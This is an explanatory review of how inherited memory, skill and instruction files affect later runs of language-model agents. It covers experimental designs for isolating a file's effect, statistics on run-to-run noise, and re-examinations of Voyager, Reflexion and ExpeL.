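# How Strongly Inherited Memories and Skill Files Change an AI Agent's Behavior

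## What one agent run passes to the next

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on its context, the text it receives for the current step. A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task over many steps. It reads a request, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses what to do next.

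A model needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to run commands or open pages. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when the run may stop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python around a single command-line tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 43 tools and keeps a memory directory for each project.

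Running an agent doesn't change the model's weights, and the context is lost when the run ends. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Information from one run can reach the next only if it is stored outside the weights and loaded into the new context. According to *Memory overview*, part of the documentation for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk".

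Stored state is everything outside the model's weights that persists between runs and can be loaded by a later run. A successor is a new run that loads files left by an earlier run or supplied by someone else. It can use a different model or harness from the run before it. For example, OpenClaw can import memory files from three other harnesses.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write a single step of an agent as

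a ~ π(a | I, o, m)

Here π is the model with frozen weights, I is the standing instructions, o is the latest observation, and m is what the agent has retrieved from memory at that step. The agent samples the action a from the resulting probabilities, so two runs with identical inputs can still differ. Luo and colleagues distinguish m from M, the whole memory store. M may hold thousands of entries, but only the few retrieved into m can affect the action.

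### The kinds of stored state

The simplest thing one run can pass to the next is a record of what happened. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "raw experience". It consists of the observations, actions and intermediate states of an earlier successful attempt, which a later run can consult or replay. An example would be the click-by-click log of buying a shirt in a simulated web shop.

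Condensed experience is a short lesson drawn from such logs, whether the attempt failed or succeeded. The lesson from the shirt purchase might be "set the size before adding the item to the cart". Some lessons are written reflections in which the model criticizes a single attempt, and others are general rules drawn from many attempts.

Skills hold procedures for acting. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, distinguishes them from other memory, which records what happened. It defines a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, the procedure itself, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which the agent calls it. The procedure can be program code. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves code that worked and runs it again for similar jobs.

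An agent run can also pass on a page of written instructions, usually in a file named SKILL.md. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support this format. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) uses a PDF-handling skill as its example. The SKILL.md file opens with a name and a description, the body explains the work, and a separate file explains how to fill in forms. The folder also holds a Python script that lists a document's form fields. The agent can run the script without reading it, and the script behaves the same way every time. Written instructions don't guarantee the same behavior each time, because the model has to read them and decide what they require.

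Project instruction files contain standing rules for a single project. The most common format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use. Typical lines give the command for installing dependencies or require single quotes and no semicolons in code.

Identity files describe the agent's tone, values, and limits. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* advises the agent to have opinions and keep private things private. It also includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is.

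Such a file can change behavior a great deal. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four of the agents differed from a default agent only in SOUL.md. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9, and one given the character of an explainer averaged 261. The study had only one agent per file, though. It also tested a favorable case, because each agent had loaded its SOUL.md and the prompt that opened each session directed the agent to act on it.

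### From writing to acting

Most files are harder to pass from one run to the next. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a user asks the agent to remember that a project's API tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program.

The agent has to write the note, and here the user asked it to. Without a request, the model selects what might be useful in a future conversation, and some sessions produce no notes. Other harnesses divide the work differently. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a background process extracts memories from finished sessions and a second agent consolidates them. Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent, puts proposed changes in an inbox, and they take effect only if the user approves them. A lesson is lost at this stage if the model doesn't record it, or if the user has to approve it and never does.

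Claude Code stores the Redis note in a separate file and lists it in an index called MEMORY.md. Both files stay on one machine, so a successor that runs on another computer or in the cloud starts without them. OpenClaw does not load memory files that its records mark as untrusted.

The successor then needs some sign that the note exists. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. If the Redis entry is on line 240, the successor begins work with no pointer to it. Similarly, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill, so the model may overlook a good procedure if its description is vague. Other systems search the store for entries that resemble the current task, and the successor finds the note only if the search returns it.

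A file is loaded when its full text enters the context. The Redis note is loaded only if the successor decides to open it. Similarly, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Skill∞* that skills take effect only when the agent loads their instructions. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents with identical skills available did worse when they chose which to load than when they were told to load them all.

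Project instructions and identity files mostly skip this step, because the harness loads them at the start of the session. They can still be cut short or left out. By default, OpenClaw cuts each file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, as OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* explains. Claude Code normally ignores a project's AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md, its own format, in the same place. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, builds its context when the session begins, so an edit to the identity or project file reaches the agent only after a restart, as Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains.

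Once the text is in the context, the model has to interpret it. Anthropic recommends writing "Use 2-space indentation" rather than "Format code properly", because a reader can check the first without guessing what it means. If two files conflict, Claude may follow either. The Redis note is fairly clear, but a successor could still think it covers every test in the project, or miss that it applies to the test it is about to run.

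A successor can load the note, understand it, and still run the tests without starting Redis. Anthropic describes memory files as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" with CLAUDE.md. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model decides. Sometimes the successor is right not to follow the note, because a user's request in the conversation overrides AGENTS.md.

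### Three origins that experiments often mix

Files that look alike on disk can have very different origins. A person may have written the file, or a model may have written it, either from general knowledge before trying the task or by distilling records of its own attempts.

Tao and colleagues compared all three on one model, GPT-6 Luna, in one harness, Codex. They used 83 tasks from SkillsBench, a collection of practical jobs with automatic checks. In their own method, an agent studies records of attempts, revises the skill and tests the new version. The pass rate is the average score on the automatic checks, and the last column gives the difference in percentage points (pp).

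| Skill supplied | Pass rate | Change from no skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – |
| Written by people | 56.4% | +10.9 pp |
| Written by the model before solving the task | 42.9% | −2.6 pp |
| Refined from records of attempts | 60.7% | +15.2 pp |

These rows differ in selection as well as authorship. The refined skills went through up to four candidate versions, with test scores and an independent review guiding the choice, while the model's unaided skills had no such process. Testing and selection presumably explain some of the gap between 42.9% and 60.7%. But a model wrote both sets of files for itself, so a study that pooled them as "self-generated skills" would report an average that describes neither set.

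In *SkillsBench* (2026), one session wrote the skills, and a fresh agent in another session received the finished files without the reasoning behind them. The writing session had no record of past attempts, so it could pass on only what the model already knew, which a successor with the same weights also knows. The results could still easily be pooled with those from studies of inheritance, because files pass from one run to the next. On three combinations of model and harness, the model-written skills left the pass rate 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points below having no skills, while human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

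Strictly speaking, a file is inherited only if it has the third origin, meaning that it contains something an earlier run learned by trying. Experiments with files from people can still show how strongly a successor responds to what it loads, but not whether agents write down anything worth passing on. Wilson and colleagues' identity files are in this group because the agents had no permission to edit them.

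In everyday use, people and agents often both shape these files. Claude Code can draft a CLAUDE.md after reading a project, and people then correct the draft. The model also writes notes automatically, but many of them record a user's corrections. A SOUL.md starts as somebody's template and may gradually change as the agent revises it. Sorting these files by origin requires their edit history, which a copy of the finished file does not include.

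### Why the strength of the effect matters

A lineage is a chain of agent runs in which each run leaves files for the next. If two lineages use the same model and harness, the only lasting difference between them is the files they pass on. If the model makes each choice with the same probability given either set of files, the lineages behave alike, however different the files look. One may still do better than the other, but only through run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated runs with identical inputs. Keeping the better lineage's files and discarding the other's then selects for luck, and the next runs will show no improvement.

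Tao and colleagues use an independent AI agent to reject any revised skill that no agent ever loaded. They reason that any gain from such a file can only be chance.

If later runs act on the memories and skill files they load, a useful discovery can outlast the run that made it, and so can a mistake or a bad habit. Selection can then act on what is passed down. Biologists ask a related question about living populations when they estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences.

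For agents with fixed weights, the strength of inheritance is measured by how much behavior changes when the stored state changes and how often the files fail to take effect at all. An average over all runs can hide the difference between the two. Suppose a file raises success from 40% to 80% in the runs that load it, but only a quarter of runs do. The average gain is 10 percentage points, the same as for a much weaker file that every run loads. A better description might get more runs to load the first file, but it wouldn't help the weaker one.

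## How to isolate the effect of a loaded file

Measuring how strongly a file changes behavior requires paired runs that use the same task, model and harness and differ only in stored state.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *SWE-Skills-Bench* to test 98 public programming skills. They matched each skill with a real GitHub repository, frozen at one version, and had a model write ten coding tasks that the skill should help with. They put the repository in a container, a self-contained copy of the files and software that a task needs, with fixed limits on processor, memory and command time, and deleted any skill folders already in it. They then gave the agent the same task in two identical copies of the container, loading the skill through the opening prompt in one and leaving it out of the other. They scored each result by the share of checks it passed in a fixed set of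 automatic tests. Across four combinations of model and harness, this came to 3,920 pairs of runs.

Both runs also need the same budget of steps, time and tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A long file uses up some of the token budget before any work begins, which is part of the file's effect. A lost network connection isn't part of that effect, so Han and colleagues repeated runs that lost their connection until they got a clean one.

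The timing of runs also matters, because a company can change a hosted model without notice. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) acknowledges that it can't rule out model drift, since many of its runs without skills were older than its runs with them. Alternating runs with and without skills over the same days avoids this problem.

### What each arm can show

An arm is a group of runs that receive the same treatment. The simplest experiment has two arms, one with the file and one without it. Additional arms can show why the results differ.

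| Arm | What the successor gets | What a comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No file | Nothing from earlier runs | The baseline |
| File available | A name and description, and the option to open the file | Against no file: the effect of access, including runs that never open it |
| File forced into context | The full text at the start | Against no file: the effect of loading. Against file available: the cost of leaving the choice to the agent |
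| Placebo file | Uninformative text of similar length and form | Against the real file: the effect of content, apart from that of extra text |
| Irrelevant file | A genuine file for some other job | Against the real file: the effect of content that fits the task |
| Corrupted file | The real file with errors put in | Against the real file: whether the successor acts on the details |
| Swapped file | A file that another agent wrote for the same kind of task | Against its own file: whether it matters whose experience the successor inherits |

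Even the no-file arm needs careful design. Han and colleagues left the skill out. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) kept the skill installed but added an instruction not to open it, so the prompts differ and the result includes any effect of that instruction. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) removed the tool that agents use to search for skills. Their prompts otherwise match, but the result also includes any effect of having a search tool.

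Adding a placebo condition can change the conclusion. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao et al., 2026) gave models short programming and data tasks with no skills, three skills found by keyword search, or three irrelevant skills of matched length. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of 1,979 tasks with no skills and 83% with the retrieved skills, or 77 fewer tasks. With the irrelevant skills, it solved 57 fewer than with none, so most of the loss probably came from the added text rather than from bad advice in the retrieved skills. The remaining difference of 20 tasks is 1 percentage point.

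Sha and colleagues then wrote tasks that depend on an arbitrary rule, such as an invented checksum, and stated the rule only in a skill. Four models solved none of these tasks with no skill or with the placebo, but solved 72% to 100% with the right skill. Extra text can't explain that gain. However, the models answered in a single attempt without tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about longer work.

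A researcher also has to choose what kind of placebo to use. Cho and Park tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on short Python problems and looked only at those where it had retrieved a skill. Its success rate fell by 17.9 points with the real skills, 15.4 with irrelevant skills and 5.0 with filler text. The harm from the real content was therefore about 13 points when measured against the filler, but less than 3 when measured against the irrelevant skills. Anything that looked like a skill seems to have lowered the model's success rate, whatever its subject. These differences are rough, because the model decided when to search and may have searched on different problems in each condition.

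Corrupted files test more directly whether a successor depends on a file's content, since one that follows the file should do worse when the file is wrong. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 15.9 points with the real skills and only 9.1 with corrupted ones, which suggests that it wasn't following the skills closely. But when corruption doesn't hurt performance, the model may have ignored the file, or it may have read the file, detected the error and set the file aside.

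Swapping files avoids that ambiguity because both files are plausible, and it comes closest to comparing two lineages. The swap works best if the same process wrote both files. *EngramBench* (2026) does something close to this. It distils one library of 20 skills from the records of 30 learning tasks and another 20 skills from a different set of records, using the same pipeline and prompt. The two libraries should therefore differ little in length or writing style. Another condition removes the core engineering procedures from the first library, leaving three basic skills. As the paper acknowledges, this shrinks the library as well as changing its content, so either change could cause a drop in success.

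Experimenters can also hide individual entries at random to estimate what each one contributes.

### Crossing skills with memory, model and harness

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these comparisons in one design. The November 2026 version describes the benchmark but gives no results because the runs were still in progress.

The benchmark has four tasks from working scientists, two in materials science and two in biology. In one, the agent must identify a crystal from an X-ray pattern and measure its repeating unit. Each task comes with the skills the contributing scientist uses for it. The agent gets no skills, skills a person picked for the task, or a whole library from which it must choose. The prompt is the same each time and never names a skill.

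Comparing the hand-picked skills with no skill shows roughly how much skills can help once somebody has found the right ones. Comparing the hand-picked skills with the library shows how much of that benefit the agent loses when it has to search. Neither comparison isolates the effect of loading, because the agent still decides whether to open a hand-picked skill. The design also has no placebo arm.

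Every skill condition runs with memory off and with memory on, in each of four harnesses, three times per task. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 runs per model, or 3,168 for the current 11 models.

All 11 models run in all four harnesses because studies often pair a company's model with that company's own harness. In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate by 24.8 points in Gemini CLI and Claude Opus 4.7's by 11.1 points in OpenHands, an open-source harness. That 13.7-point gap reflects the harnesses as well as the models. When both models ran in OpenHands, the gap was 7.9 points, and Opus 4.7 gained more in Claude Code (18.2 points) than in OpenHands.

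Han and colleagues found that 40 of their 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the same model moved between Codex and Claude Code. Chance alone would produce many of these changes, because most of the skills had effects near zero and each task ran only once per arm.

Harnesses also come with different tools. One with a good built-in data reader might gain little from a skill about reading data. Dong and colleagues therefore let each task specify its tools, and they give every harness an equivalent set.

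### Keeping trials apart

Memory can bias an experiment on skills without anyone noticing. If an agent fails a task, saves a note about the mistake, and then succeeds when it repeats the task, the researcher may credit the skill for an improvement that may have come from the note. The two attempts are also not independent, so counting them as separate evidence overstates the result.

For runs with memory off, Dong and colleagues start each one in a new temporary workspace and never resume an earlier session. Runs can't share history folders, caches or memory stores, but they may reuse the login credentials for the model. If a harness can't switch memory off, each run gets its own empty store. After a run, the researchers collect the output and logs and write nothing where a later run could read it.

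With memory on, the agent may use records of earlier successes from the same experimental condition. It may then have more records to use in the third repeat than in the first, so the order of runs becomes part of the treatment. Dong and colleagues keep the order fixed and take their main results from the runs without memory.

### Answers in the file

A file can raise the score simply by containing the answer. *SkillsBench* calls such a skill a "hidden answer key". To exclude these, it requires each skill to serve a whole class of problems, and an automatic check rejects skills that contain a task's file paths, special numbers or expected outputs, or commands copied from the reference solution.

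Borderline cases can still get through. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of an earlier version of the benchmark, describes a task about changes in hedge fund holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025. The skill for this task didn't contain the answer, but it had a script for comparing exactly those two quarters, and the same person had written both the task and the skill. The review proposes that one person write the task and another write the skill from a general description of the work.

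Separate authors can't solve the problem for inherited files, because the agent that writes the file has already attempted a task. If its successor gets the same task, the file may contain the final answer or guesses about the hidden tests. *SkillRevise* (2026), a method for improving skills from records of failed attempts, has a manual checklist for this. The checklist bars final answers, copied solution steps, hidden test details and benchmark-specific facts from anything the agent keeps, but it allows an instruction to look up the relevant file paths at run time.

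Whether a stored answer counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. If an agent writes down an answer and its successor uses it, that is inheritance, but it doesn't show that the lineage has learned anything it could use on a new task. Showing that requires a test on tasks that the earlier runs never saw.

The successor may also find the answer outside the loaded file. Dong and colleagues block general internet access, including access to the publications their tasks are based on, and discard any run that tries to reach a blocked source.

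### Counting rescued and broken tasks

When each task runs once with the file and once without, and each run either passes or fails, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Passes with the file | Fails with the file |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without it** | a: no change | c: broken |
| **Fails without it** | b: rescued | d: no change |

Cho and Park derive the estimate by giving each rescued task +1, each broken task −1 and all others 0. The total is b − c, so the average effect over n tasks is

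effect = (b − c) / n

Suppose that a file rescues 14 of 100 tasks and breaks 8. The effect is (14 − 8) / 100, or +6 percentage points.

McNemar's exact test measures how easily chance could produce this result. If the file made no difference, each of the 22 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a rescue or a break, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, would occur about 29% of the time. The approximate 95% interval for the effect runs from −3 to +15 points.

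With 22 changed tasks, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5, a gain of 12 points, for the probability to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A file that rescued 6 tasks and broke none would also have an effect of +6 points, but the probability would be 0.03. Papers should therefore report both counts, b and c, as well as the difference.

### Repeated runs and resampled tasks

Some of those 22 changes may have nothing to do with the file. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks without changing anything. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, didn't eliminate the differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to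 different solutions.

One of these agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so it solved about 37% on some attempts but not others. In an experiment with one run per arm, any of these tasks could count as rescued or broken even if both arms were identical.

Running each task several times with and without the file gives a success rate for each condition instead of a single pass or fail. If a task passes in two of five runs without the file and four of five with it, it contributes a difference of +0.4. The comparison pairs results by task rather than by individual run, because the third run with the file has no special connection to the third run without it.

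Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that repetition can reduce from the noise that it can't. For a difference between two arms, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) is approximately

SE = √[(V_task + V_run / R) / n]

Here V_run is the variance from repeating the same runs, V_task is the variance in the file's true effect from task to task, and R is the number of runs per arm. In the example above, the two variances add up to about 0.216, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points with one run per arm. If V_run made up three quarters of that total, five runs per arm would cut the standard error to 2.9 points, and a gain of 6 points would just be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. With only 100 tasks, even unlimited repeats wouldn't bring the standard error below 2.3 points.

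Wang finds that when two models are compared on the same questions, run-to-run noise usually makes up most of the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A bootstrap over tasks estimates the remaining uncertainty without new runs. The researcher draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the effect using the same draw for both arms. Dong and colleagues do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

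Resampling must draw whole tasks, with all their repeats, because five runs of 100 tasks are not 500 independent observations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, notes that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be over three times as large as the usual ones.

Bootstrapping can't make up for having too few tasks, and SkillBuffBench currently has four. If a skill helped on all four, every resample would show a gain and the interval would exclude zero. But even if the skill did nothing and each task were equally likely to come out ahead or behind, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight. Readers will need to interpret the benchmark's early intervals cautiously.

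Researchers can also check the procedure on a case where the true effect is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. For stored state, researchers can run the no-file arm twice and compare the scores. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a 4-point gain with a file is weak evidence that the file helped.

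### Changes that the score misses

A file can make a successor work quite differently without changing its score. In 69.2% of Han and colleagues' pairs, the runs with and without the skill had identical test results. About half of these pairs passed every check in both runs, so the skill could not have raised their scores.

Partial credit can show differences that pass-or-fail scoring misses. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had one model turn each task into a checklist and another mark the items using the log of the run. They scored 879 pairs of runs from *SkillsBench*, one with a skill and one without, in which both runs failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. Rises and falls were almost equally common, which calls for caution because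 two runs without a skill might differ just as often. Qin and colleagues marked the same logs again to check whether their scoring was repeatable, but this doesn't measure how much the agent varies between runs.

An agent's actions can give clearer evidence. One of Han and colleagues' skills explains how to use Viper, a library for managing a program's settings. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. The average share of checks passed was also higher with the skill, at 77.3% compared with 59.6%. The change in library use helps show that this gain was real. Han and colleagues tested 98 skills and found a statistically significant overall effect for six, but up to about five could have passed such a test by luck.

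The steps an agent takes can also explain why a file works in one setting and not another. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41 points. With the skill, the agent installed the software needed to run the tests in all ten tasks, up from four without it. The other three combinations of model and harness installed the software in nine or ten tasks even without the skill, and they got no consistent benefit from it.

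Some files change a choice that a test of the final result may not check. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) examines a skill for the command-line program of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agent reliably typed the program's old name, "huggingface-cli", without the skill, but switched to the new name, "hf", across several commands when the skill was loaded.

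For each run, Dong and colleagues plan to record the tokens, cost, elapsed time, tool calls and retries, as well as which skills were available and which the agent loaded and used. They also keep the full log, which shows the order of the steps. A file that leaves the success rate at 60% but halves the cost has still had an effect. With this many measurements, some will differ by chance, so researchers need to choose the important ones before they see the results.

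## The first experiments: Voyager, Reflexion and ExpeL

Researchers began comparing agents with and without stored state in 2023, using models far weaker than today's. Three agents from that year introduced most of the kinds of stored state now in use. Voyager saved working code, Reflexion wrote down lessons after failures, and ExpeL kept full records of past attempts and general rules drawn from them. Researchers have since re-examined the ideas behind all three, and some of the reported gains have shrunk or disappeared.

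### Voyager's library of code

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather raw materials to make better and better tools. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a JavaScript function to carry it out. The harness runs the function and returns any error messages. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game. After seeing the error, it rewrote the function to craft a wooden axe.

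A second copy of GPT-4 then uses the agent's inventory and surroundings to judge whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the second copy suggests a fix and the first tries again. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

Functions that pass the check go into the library. GPT-3.5 describes each one in up to six sentences, and the harness converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice, and the harness finds the five functions whose descriptions are closest in meaning to that advice and the latest feedback from the game. It adds their code to GPT-4's prompt. New functions can call old ones. For example, the function for catching fish calls another that crafts a fishing rod.

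The paper's best-known result is that Voyager made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, an open-source agent that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds needed to reach each level, with the number of successful runs out of three in brackets. Runs stopped after 160 rounds.

| Tool level | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
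|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 (3/3) | 7 (3/3) | 6 (3/3) |
| Stone | 94 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) |
| Iron | 135 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) |
| Diamond | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | 102 (1/3) |

Without its library, Voyager was still about 13 times faster than AutoGPT at reaching the wooden level, so nearly all of that speed-up came from other parts of the system. The library also made little difference to how quickly the agent made stone tools. It may have helped with iron and diamond tools, but the iron results varied widely between runs and the diamond result comes from a single success. Wang and colleagues also counted the different items the agent found. Without the library, the count levelled off late in the run. Removing the checker cut it by 73%, and setting tasks in random order cut it by 93%.

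The transfer test gives better evidence of the library's effect. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four tasks it hadn't seen, with a limit of 50 rounds. They also gave the library to AutoGPT.

| Task | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with library | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | – (0/3) | 39 (1/3) | 36 (2/3) | 19 (3/3) |
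| Golden sword | – (0/3) | 30 (1/3) | 30 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Lava bucket | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | 27 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) |
| Compass | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) | 26 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the success rate barely changed. But the library reduced the average number of rounds by 22% to 47%, depending on the task.

AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's skill library and in none without it. If the attempts were independent and the library had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 9% of the time. This was an early case of a successor using files from a different harness. AutoGPT probably failed the other eight attempts partly because it had no checker and treated a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error. The particular skills may have had little to do with the gain, because any working Minecraft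 code could have shown GPT-4 how to write valid commands.

Later experiments, such as Tao and colleagues' test of refined skills, support the idea that tested procedures can help a successor. It is less certain that agents with large libraries reuse much of what they store.

### Reflexion's written lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) studied a simpler loop. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a fixed rule, a set of tests or another model) decides whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The harness adds the reflection to the prompt, and the agent starts the task again. The memory holds at most the last one to three reflections.

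In one example from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out through text commands, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where there was also a lamp, but went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp there. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there first. The second attempt succeeded within a few steps. The room hadn't changed between attempts, so the reflection gave the agent part of the answer to this task, which wouldn't help in a room with the lamp somewhere else.

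With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished 22 points lower. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reflections raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points, depending on the model and prompting method. Retrying without reflections never corrected an answer that was wrong the first time, which is surprising because repeated runs of the same agent usually differ considerably.

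Reflexion raised GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%. The agent wrote its own tests to decide whether to try again. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the same method lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped too early. Reflections also brought no clear gain in WebShop, the simulated online shop, or for StarChat-beta, a weaker model that scored 26% on HumanEval with or without them.

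Two further experiments were meant to show what the reflection itself contributed. In the first, the agent answered HotPotQA questions with the relevant passages already in its prompt. Giving it the record of its last attempt improved its score, and adding a written reflection raised the score by another 8 points, a net gain of eight questions out of 100. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions the agent got right only with the reflection and how many it got right only without it.

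The second experiment separated reflection from test feedback, using GPT-4 on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust.

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Without tests** | 60% | 52% |
| **With tests** | 60% | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its code was already correct, and it made harmful changes. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but failed to fix them. Only the combination beat the starting score, and its 8-point gain amounts to just four problems. Even if the full method solved four additional problems and lost none that were previously solved, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

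Later work narrowed the claims about reflection. In the HotPotQA experiment, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and allowed another attempt only if the answer was wrong. In ordinary use, the correct answer isn't available. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 with and without this help. On one reasoning benchmark, the model scored 75.9% on its first attempt and 84.3% when the correct answers determined when it should stop revising. When it had to decide for itself, its score fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On another benchmark, it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. According to the research summary in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), models have more trouble finding their errors than correcting them.

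In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion and two other complex agents five times each on HumanEval. They compared them with warming, a simple method that calls GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passes the example tests in the problem. Warming stores no lessons, but its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the best agent's, and Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming. Reflexion's gain on HumanEval is therefore real, but an agent can get about the same gain by testing its code and trying again. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks.

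### ExpeL's records and insights

Reflexion tested each lesson on the task that produced it. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the agent instead learned from one half of the tasks and had a single attempt at each task in the other half.

During training, the agent uses Reflexion to attempt each task up to four times, and the harness saves every attempt in the first store. GPT-4 then builds the second store, a list of insights, by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task and by looking for patterns across successes on different tasks. It can add an insight, edit one, or vote one up or down. Each new insight starts with a count of two. Edits and upvotes raise the count, downvotes lower it, and an insight is deleted when its count reaches zero.

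At test time, GPT-3.5 receives the whole list of insights and the successful records that most resemble the new task. One ALFWorld insight was that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. An agent without the insights searched the countertops, cabinets and drawers and failed, while the agent with them found the pan on a burner.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested each store separately. The baseline agent used ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, with a few fixed examples in its prompt. The WebShop score measures how well the purchase matches the request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

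| Stored state | HotPotQA success | ALFWorld success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 40% | 0.665 |
| Insights only | 36% | 50% | 0.675 |
| Records only | 31% | 55% | 0.670 |
| Both | 39% | 59% | 0.701 |

Insights helped more with answering questions, and records helped more with household tasks, where the agent must issue commands in the right form and order. The difference was largest for tasks that involved heating an object. The agent completed 13% of these at baseline, 12% with insights alone, and 43% with records.

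When the harness picked successful records at random instead of by similarity, ALFWorld success fell from 59% to 42.5%, barely above the baseline. This test resembles the arm of a modern experiment in which the agent gets an irrelevant file. It suggests that the gain came from the records' content, since the random ones had the same form. If this version of the agent kept its insights, as seems likely, the random records also cancelled most of the benefit that insights gave on their own.

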